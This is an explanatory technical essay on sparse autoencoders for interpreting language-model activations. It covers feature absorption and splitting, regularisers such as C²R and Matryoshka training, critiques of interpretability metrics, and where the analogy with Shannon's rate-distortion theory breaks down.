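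The Matching Pursuit SAE, whose encoder is the greedy search of the same name, had the lowest reconstruction error but did badly on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best latents, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly on every measure. Matching Pursuit still had the lowest error and Matryoshka the best latents when the researchers varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees.

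Packing the same concepts into fewer dimensions makes their directions overlap more. This raised the error for the other designs but lowered it for Matching Pursuit, even as its latents got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the greedy search fits the accidental overlaps between concepts.

The white-noise bound limits how much such fitting is possible. With 4,096 atoms and 25 active, any dictionary leaves at least 75% of white noise unexplained in 1,536 dimensions and 58% in 768, but the minimum is only 19% in 256 dimensions. An encoder that searches for good combinations of atoms can get closer to that minimum than one that computes every latent in a single pass. Part of the searching encoder's lower error may therefore be unrelated to concepts.

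Stronger correlations between concepts improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. This also supports the hedging account, because one would expect both effects if the SAEs were merging concepts that tend to occur together.

Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain the information that the SAEs miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this gap to the SAE architectures and training. The objective is also at fault. They chose SAEs with a quarter as many latents as there are concepts, and in an SAE that narrow, mixing concepts lowers the squared error, so even a perfect optimiser might do no better.

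### Splitting and absorption by letter

The theory predicts that splitting and absorption increase when active latents are scarce, because both reduce the number of active latents needed. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests this on the Gemma Scope SAEs using the first letter of a word, which is easy to label.

To detect splitting, the study trains a probe to recognise a letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than a threshold, the study counts the letter as split. Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for "L" but barely changed it for "N". Across SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splitting was more common in the sparser ones.

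To detect absorption, the study first uses the probe to find the main latents for a letter. It then looks for words on which these latents don't fire but a latent specific to the word carries the letter's direction. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on most such words but not on "short". Absorption was more common in wider or sparser SAEs.

Both trends with sparsity match the prediction. The trend with width also makes sense, because a wide SAE has enough latents to use some for individual words. However, the two measures may overlap, because if one specific latent absorbs a large share of a letter's words, adding it to the probe will raise the F1 score and make the letter look split.

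Later measurements show that width and sparsity leave much of the variation in absorption unexplained. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 100 active latents on several models. The absorption rate was 19% on Gemma-2-2B and 15% on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. None of the theories described so far predicts a gap of that size between models.

Their splitting scores are also less precise than they look. The score is the average number of latents per letter, so with 26 letters it can only change in steps of 1/26. A drop from 1.1154 to 1.0769 means the count for one letter fell by one.

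### Penalties that look across inputs

Jin and colleagues state their claim that L1 and TopK both reward splitting and absorption as a lemma, which also covers partial absorption.

The proof considers a general concept with strength z₁ and a perpendicular specific one with strength z₂. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much of the general concept the specific latent takes over. On inputs with both concepts, the general latent has the value (1 − α)z₁ and the specific one has √(α²z₁² + z₂²). Even slight absorption lowers the L1 norm. With z₁ = z₂ = 1, for example, the norm falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5. Under TopK, absorption improves sparsity only at α = 1, when the general latent switches off.

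The lemma assumes equally good reconstruction. This is possible only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio, as in the earlier example of a split latent. Jin and colleagues do not state this condition.

The proposed remedy, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R), adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar atom and adds the L2 norms of the two latents' values over the batch. It then multiplies this sum by the squared cosine between the atoms, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

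Suppose a batch of 100 inputs contains 10 animals, 2 of them birds, and all strengths are 1. Absorption lowers the L1 norm but raises the batch sum:

| | Active latents in the batch | L1 norm | Batch sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" fires on all 10 | 12 | 12 | √10 + √2 = 4.58 |
| "Bird" absorbs "animal" | 10 | 10.83 | √8 + √4 = 4.83 |

The batch sum alone would not remove absorption completely. In this example it is lowest at α = 1/3, where it is 4.47. In general its minimum lies at

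α = 1/(1 + √(A/B))

where A is the sum of z₁² over inputs with only the general concept, and B is the sum of z₂² over inputs with both. Jin and colleagues measured a median A/B of about 82 in trained SAEs, which puts the minimum at about α = 0.1. The cosine factor deals with the rest, because it makes the penalty zero when the two atoms are perpendicular. It also means that C²R may push apart atoms for distinct concepts whose true directions overlap, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

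### What the alternatives give up

Matryoshka SAEs change the objective by also training nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation as accurately as possible on their own. In the version that Jin and colleagues trained, these groups are the first 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the latents. When an early group is used alone, specific latents in later groups cannot fill the gaps left by its general latents, which discourages absorption. The full SAE may reconstruct less well because its early latents must also work in the smaller groups.

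Jin and colleagues compared these designs with BatchTopK and with OrtSAE, which penalises similar atoms directly. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The figures are averages over five training runs. The KL score measures how well the SAE preserves the language model's output probabilities, from 0 (equivalent to zeroing the activations) to 1 (no change).

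| SAE | KL score | Absorption rate | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 | 1.096 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 | 1.067 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 | 1.058 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.9628 | 0.066 | 1.038 |

Matryoshka training cut absorption by about four fifths. Its KL score fell by only 0.0024, but scores on this scale bunch near 1 because zeroing is so destructive. The remaining divergence was about 6% higher for the Matryoshka SAE than for BatchTopK. C²R cut absorption by about two thirds with no measurable loss. *C²R* states in its text that its method has the lowest absorption in this comparison, but the reported figure for Matryoshka is lower. The differences in splitting are too small to rank the methods, since the confidence intervals for BatchTopK and C²R overlap.

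Neither result is uniform across models and layers. At layer 20 of Gemma, in what appears to be a single run, the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly better KL score than BatchTopK and still had much less absorption. On Qwen3-8B, C²R's score was 0.9874 against 0.9889, or about 14% more damage. On Gemma, doubling the weight of C²R's penalty reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but lowered the KL score from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest weight that left reconstruction intact, which partly explains why the main comparison shows no such drop.

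C²R apparently reduced absorption at the same L0 without raising the error, so greater monosemanticity may not always increase error. This suggests that ordinary BatchTopK training does not reach the best available trade-off between the two. Better training objectives could therefore help, whereas Mencattini and colleagues had concluded that progress requires different training data. The evidence is incomplete, because absorption is only one kind of mixing and the KL score is not squared error.

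### An audit of nine metrics

Researchers cannot measure polysemanticity directly in a language model, so they rely on proxies such as the absorption rate. Mencattini and colleagues tried to check these proxies against their theorem that a stricter limit on polysemanticity never improves the best achievable rate or error. They used published scores for Gemma SAEs from SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests.

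The audit covers every pair of SAEs in which one has a lower L0 or a lower error than the other and is not higher on either measure. According to Mencattini and colleagues, this better compressor should be the more polysemantic. They count a violation whenever a metric ranks the pair in the opposite order. A faithful metric should have a violation rate of 0, and 0.5 is chance. They also compute a rank correlation over the whole set, where +1 means full agreement.

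In AutoInterp, one language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description where it will fire. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test whether switching off chosen latents has the intended effect on a classifier. Disentanglement tests whether one can edit a single attribute of an entity, such as a city, without changing its other attributes, and isolation tests only whether the other attributes stay the same.

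| Metric | Violations, TopK | Correlation, TopK | Violations, ReLU | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| TPP | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| Isolation | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
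| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that AutoInterp, the most resource-intensive, tracks it worst. They consider passing their test a necessary condition for any valid metric.

It is not a necessary condition, because the theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity any SAE can reach within given limits, while the audit compares individual SAEs. Suppose two concepts never occur together and each is present on 10% of inputs. One SAE has an atom for each concept, so its L0 is 0.2 and its error and true polysemanticity are both zero. A badly trained SAE has one correct atom and one that mixes the two concepts equally. Its L0 is also 0.2, but its error is 0.05 and its polysemanticity is 0.25. The first SAE is better on both error and polysemanticity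 at the same L0, and the audit would count the pair as a violation by the true measure of polysemanticity.

Applying the theorem exactly as stated would not help either. It holds for any number computed from an SAE, so every metric would pass, including a random one. Metrics can fail the audit only because it uses a stricter condition than the theorem's.

The audit's choice of pairs makes failures likely. Among SAEs of the same width and design, a lower L0 normally comes with a higher error, so pairs in which one SAE is better on both probably differ mostly in width, length of training or how well training went. Wider SAEs have less hedging, so a faithful metric might well rate the better compressor as less polysemantic. BatchTopK with and without C²R could be such a pair. L0 is the same, and C²R has the better KL score and far less absorption. If squared error follows the KL score, the audit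 would count this pair as a failure of the absorption metric.

The violation rate expected by chance can also be below 0.5, because equal scores do not count as violations and ties therefore lower the rate. The splitting score probably has many ties, since it changes in steps of 1/26. This would explain how its violation rate on ReLU SAEs can be 0.41 while its rank correlation is negative.

AutoInterp's rate of 0.99 on ReLU SAEs needs an explanation, because noise would not produce it. SAEs with lower L0 and lower error almost always got better AutoInterp scores. Their latents may be more monosemantic, or just easier to describe. Using a simpler method based on word patterns, Gao and colleagues found that latents generally became easier to explain as SAEs grew wider and sparser. A result from *C²R* adds to the doubt about AutoInterp. When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine factor from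 their penalty, the AutoInterp score rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but the KL score fell sharply to 0.84 and the atoms became much more alike. Sparse probing's good result may be incidental too, because probes improve as L0 rises towards 200 and the audit favours metrics that improve with looser limits.

Artificial data allow a fairer test of the metrics because the quality of each SAE is known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) runs such a test on 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench* data, covering five designs and seven values of L0. It adds a perfect SAE, which has the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent concepts. It also adds three deliberately broken SAEs, two with random weights and one with its atoms shuffled among the latents. A metric that tracks monosemanticity should rank the perfect SAE first and the broken ones last, whatever their L0 and error.

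## Where the analogy with classical rate-distortion theory fails

Several conclusions that hold for Shannon's rate-distortion curve do not hold for a plot of an SAE's error against its L0, although the two look alike. Researchers can recover some of these conclusions by changing what they measure.

### Active latents carry different amounts of information

In Shannon's theory, an event that always happens carries no information, but L0 counts it in full. Suppose ten of the 65 active latents in the GPT-2 SAE fired on every token. The receiver would know this in advance, so the sender would only have to identify the other 55, which takes 561 bits instead of 648, but L0 would still be 65. If the ten latents also had constant values, one could remove them and add their contributions to the decoder bias, which would lower L0 to 55 without changing the reconstruction.

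The values of the latents cause a larger problem. An arbitrary real number has no finite description, so if activations vary continuously, the mutual information between x and x̂ is generally infinite, even for an SAE with an L0 of 1 and a large error. We therefore can't place an SAE on Shannon's plot until we decide how coarsely to round its latents, as in the proofs of the white-noise bound.

Rounding also determines which latents count as zero. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a sparse coding method on GPT-2 activations, adjusting the code for each activation in 100 small steps. None of the coefficients ended at exactly zero, so the L0 was the full width of 16,896. When they ignored values below 0.00001, it was about 18.6. The number of bits needed to encode the coefficients hardly depends on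 whether these tiny values are ignored, because any reasonable rounding turns them into zeros.

### A trained SAE gives only an upper bound

R(D) is a minimum over all possible codes, whereas each point on an SAE's curve comes from one training run with one architecture. With rounded latents and the rate in bits, the following holds at any given error:

R(D) ≤ best sparse code ≤ best SAE ≤ trained SAE

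Here a sparse code is any sum of a few dictionary atoms, regardless of how the encoder finds them. A trained SAE may need many bits because the activations are complex, but a poor encoder or poor training may also add many bits.

O'Neill and colleagues study the gap that the encoder causes. Sparse coding searches for a good code for each activation separately, which is slow. An SAE instead learns a single function and applies it to every activation, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the resulting codes are than those found by the best search.

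The theorem concerns n concepts in a space of d < n dimensions, where two or more concepts may be present at once. It assumes that the concept directions are different enough for a search to recover every code. Even then, an encoder that multiplies by one matrix and applies a ReLU can't recover all of them.

To see why, suppose it could. When concept i is present with strength s, latent i must equal s, whether or not concept j is also present. Before the ReLU, the encoder adds the contributions of the two concepts, so concept j must contribute exactly zero to latent i. The same holds for every pair. Each of the n latents would then respond only to its own concept, which requires n linearly independent concept directions, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d.

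For example, suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the encoder uses the same three directions. When one concept is active, the ReLU inputs are 1, −½ and −½, so the code is correct. When two are active, the inputs are ½, ½ and −1. The right two latents fire, but at half strength, so the squared reconstruction error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix the code for pairs, but a single concept's latent would then fire at twice the correct strength.

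The argument uses only the values of active latents, so it also covers TopK and JumpReLU encoders, which leave those values unchanged. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the gap for either. The theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery. An encoder may still recover most codes approximately, as earlier work proved under assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

The experiments give some idea of the gap's size. On layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 with 35.7 active latents. An SAE of the same width with an extra hidden layer in its encoder had an error of 0.055 with 31.1 active latents, about a tenth less error and an eighth fewer latents. These figures come from one run of each SAE at one penalty weight. The slow sparse coding method had an error of 0.070, but with far fewer active latents, and O'Neill and colleagues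 had not tuned it for data of this size.

According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training is good enough. Researchers can estimate the encoder's share of the error by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and searching for a better code for each activation. Reducing this error may not improve the latents. The more complex encoder's latents scored higher on O'Neill and colleagues' automated interpretability test, with a median F1 score of 0.83 against about 0.6. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, however, the SAE whose encoder searches for codes had the lowest error but poor latents.

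### A receiver who has GPT-2

Shannon's codes encode long blocks of symbols together, while an SAE encodes each activation separately. For independent Gaussian numbers at one bit each, block coding can reduce the mean squared error only from 0.363σ² towards 0.25σ². It can help much more with a language model's activations, because the text determines all of them.

If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can transmit the text and the receiver can run GPT-2 on it to obtain every activation exactly. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token takes at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, compared with 1,405 bits for the SAE's lossy code.

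GPT-2 can shorten the message further because it predicts each token from the ones before it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports an average prediction loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, that is about 4.5 bits per token.

A sender could beat the SAE even without coding activations in blocks. To transmit a single activation from the end of a 128-token passage, the sender could transmit the whole passage in about 580 bits, assuming the same average GPT-2 loss per token. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since GPT-2 predicts less well when it has little context.

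| What the sender transmits | Bits per activation | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| SAE code, with indices as a list | 1,405 | 7% |
| The whole passage for one activation, using GPT-2's predictions | About 580 | None |
| Each token once, with labels of equal length | 15.6 | None |
| Each token once, using GPT-2's predictions | About 4.5 | None |

Even if the receiver needs all of GPT-2, a saving of 1,400 bits per token makes up for the model's size within 1.5 million tokens. Its roughly 124 million weights take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each.

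R(D) for GPT-2's activations is therefore at most about 4.5 bits per token at any level of error, including zero. The Gaussian estimate of 1,473 bits for a 7% error was a valid but very loose upper bound. The SAE needs nearly all of its 1,405 bits because its decoder can only add up atoms. So the length of an SAE's code is a poor estimate of how much information the activations contain.

The code that uses GPT-2 has a far better rate and distortion than the SAE, but it is useless as an explanation because a reader would have to understand GPT-2 to make sense of it. A fair comparison has to be restricted to decoders that are about equally easy to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues impose such a restriction by requiring additivity. But the length of the shortest code under such a restriction is no longer R(D), so Shannon's coding theorem does not give it.

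### Frontiers that are not convex

R(D) is convex because a sender can alternate between codes. If one code has a rate of 1 and an error of 0.5, and another has a rate of 3 and an error of 0.1, using each half the time gives a rate of 2 and an error of 0.3. A single SAE can't alternate between codes, and the frontier for the monosemantic SAEs of Mencattini and colleagues was a staircase rather than a convex curve.

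Training with a sparsity penalty can miss SAEs on a frontier that isn't convex. Suppose these two codes are the best SAEs with one and three active latents, and the best SAE with two has an error of 0.45. Training that minimises the error plus λ times L0 should never produce the SAE with two, because its loss is lower than the first code's only if λ is below 0.05 and lower than the second's only if λ is above 0.35. TopK training with k = 2 could still find it. Varying λ and varying k can therefore produce different curves from the same set of SAEs, whereas the two methods would agree if the frontier were convex.

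Random choices can fill the gaps between steps. In an earlier example, a monosemantic SAE with latents for concepts present on 30% and 20% of inputs had a rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.1. The next step was a rate of 0.4 and an error of 0.2. If the latent for the 20% concept stays off on a random quarter of that concept's occurrences, the rate is 0.45 and the error is 0.15, halfway between the two. Shannon's minimum is taken over a set of rules that includes random ones like this.

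This repair is unattractive for interpretability. A latent that randomly misses a quarter of its concept's occurrences is harder to understand, and someone looking for feature absorption might mistake the misses for absorption. Alternating between two complete SAEs avoids the random misses, but the receiver needs both dictionaries and a reader has to learn two sets of latents. Plotting the SAEs as separate points is usually better than joining them with a line, because no single SAE can reach the points in between.

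### Squared error and what the network uses

Shannon's theorem works with any distortion measure that is an average over the symbols in a block. SAE training normally uses squared error, as do the Gaussian formula, reverse water-filling and the white-noise bound. But a small change to an activation in one direction may greatly alter a language model's output, while a large change in another direction hardly alters it. An SAE trained on squared error may then use many of its latents for variation that doesn't affect the model's output.

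Braun and colleagues tested this by training SAEs end to end. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model, and penalised the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. They kept the L1 penalty and froze GPT-2's weights. A second version also penalised squared error in the activations of later layers. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, both versions raised GPT-2's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE did.

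The following three SAEs, from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, raise the prediction loss by similar amounts. The last column gives k(B + log₂ m), where B is 7 bits per value and m counts only the latents that ever fire.

| Training objective | L0 | Latents that fire | Increase in prediction loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 1,504 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 589 |
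| Final predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 768 |

By this measure, more than half of the ordinary SAE's bits described things that had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Its atoms were also more tightly clustered, with an average cosine between nearest neighbours 0.17 higher than in the SAE trained on final predictions alone. Braun and colleagues use this cosine as a rough sign of feature splitting, so some of the splitting may serve only to reduce squared error.

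The SAE trained only on final predictions had a much larger squared error in every later layer. It may therefore lead GPT-2 to the right answer through computations the model would not normally perform, in which case its latents would be a poor guide to the original computation. Adding the penalty on later layers mostly removed this extra error while keeping most of the gain. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data, or a dictionary two thirds larger, did not noticeably improve its results.

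This objective also departs from Shannon's setting. GPT-2 combines information from several tokens, so an error in one activation can change the predictions for later tokens. The total distortion is therefore not an average of separate errors for each activation, and the closed-form formulas no longer apply.

Predictions are not the only alternative to squared error. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks whether the same information can still be read out of the reconstruction by a newly fitted linear predictor. Let X be a matrix with one activation in each of its n rows, and let y be a list of n numbers to predict from them. A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives the predictions K_X y, where

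K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the penalty on the regression's weights. The distortion for this target is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², the squared difference between predictions from the activations and predictions from their reconstructions.

Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but differ in this distortion. For example, given two perpendicular activations of length 1, one reconstruction might stretch the first to length 1.5, and another might do the same to the second. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. With λ = 0.5, the first reconstruction changes the prediction of a target that picks out the first activation, with a distortion of 0.037, but not the prediction of a target that picks out the second. The second reconstruction does the reverse, so which one is better depends on the target someone wants to predict.

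Deshpande added the average of this distortion over random targets to the training loss. In three pairs of runs on GPT-2 small, with about 31 active latents, this average was 10.6% to 11.4% lower than with ordinary training, and squared error did not rise. The SAEs trained this way were clearly better than the ordinary ones on about two thirds of the random targets and clearly worse on about 9%.

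The new SAEs also preserved GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text at least as well. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In a single comparison on another small model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents were slightly worse at recognising concepts. Changing the distortion measure can therefore improve one use of the activations and harm another, so researchers need to choose it for a particular purpose.

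### Compression does not need the true code

Even with a suitable measure of error, a good code need not use the same concepts as the network. Jeong and Kim distinguish sparse recovery, which aims to find the unknown sparse code that produced a signal, from sparse representation, which aims only to approximate the signal. "There is no *true* representation," they write, adding that a good dictionary should offer several alternatives with similar distortion. These alternatives are harmless for compression, but for interpretability they mean that a low error can't identify the right explanation. Some alternatives differ only by a relabelling, but others can use entirely different directions.

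*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested recovery on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts present at a time. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all concepts were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no concepts. Only three of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom in the BatchTopK SAE.

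These three SAEs explained 67% of data that had a sparse structure, leaving 33% unexplained. By the formula for random dictionaries with a greedy encoder, 3,200 random atoms with 20 active would leave only about 25% of white noise unexplained in 100 dimensions, even if all coefficients were positive. At this size, reconstruction error alone could hardly have shown whether the SAEs had found the structure.

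The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts, so recovery was possible in this setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. When they made some concepts much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the concepts and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

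Real language models don't come with a list of concepts, but researchers can compare a trained model with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They measured reconstruction and used an automated test like AutoInterp to measure interpretability.

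In many settings, the SAEs for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations. Interpretability then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that the SAE can compress the random network's activations because of structure in the text. Text is a sparse source, since any given word is rare, and a random network still represents the same token consistently. If x = Az with a sparse z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WA)z, which has different atoms but the same sparse code. A latent that fires only on the word "trainers" is also easy to describe.

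Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while latents in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude only that average scores can't show whether the latents reflect anything the model has learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

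Earlier results were more favourable to the metrics. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found much more meaningful structure in models trained to play board games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, so a random network benefits less from its input.

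These results also make Gaussian noise with the same covariance a less convincing baseline. In another experiment, Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and matching Gaussian noise through a small random network. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed both more accurately after the network than before it. An SAE could therefore do better on activations than on Gaussian noise merely because the activations had passed through a network, trained or not. A randomly initialised copy of the model is a stricter baseline.

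Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the atoms fixed at random directions, the encoder weights fixed at random values, or each atom kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction. In their main comparison, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge, and their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85.

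The limit of 0.8 still leaves atoms considerable room to learn. An atom at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions nearly every concept direction is almost perpendicular to a random start. Good scores from those SAEs show that an SAE can do well on these metrics with atoms that remain mostly random, but not that random atoms are enough.

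### Criteria instead of theorems

Shannon's proof that no code can achieve distortion D at a rate below R(D) applies to every code, including an SAE with rounded latents, and the white-noise bound relies on it. His proof that some codes come close to R(D) doesn't carry over to SAEs, because those codes can use long blocks and arbitrary decoders, which an SAE can't. For GPT-2's activations, the lower bound is true but nearly useless, since R(D) is at most 4.5 bits per token.

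The theory can be defended more modestly as a source of criteria for comparing SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues use it to work out what a measure of polysemanticity should look like, although their theorem about the best possible SAEs did not justify their audit of individual SAEs. Deshpande proposes measuring a rate that includes the choice of latents, their values and the dictionary, to determine when a gain in readout accuracy is worth a longer description. That proposal doesn't require SAEs to be near Shannon's limit.
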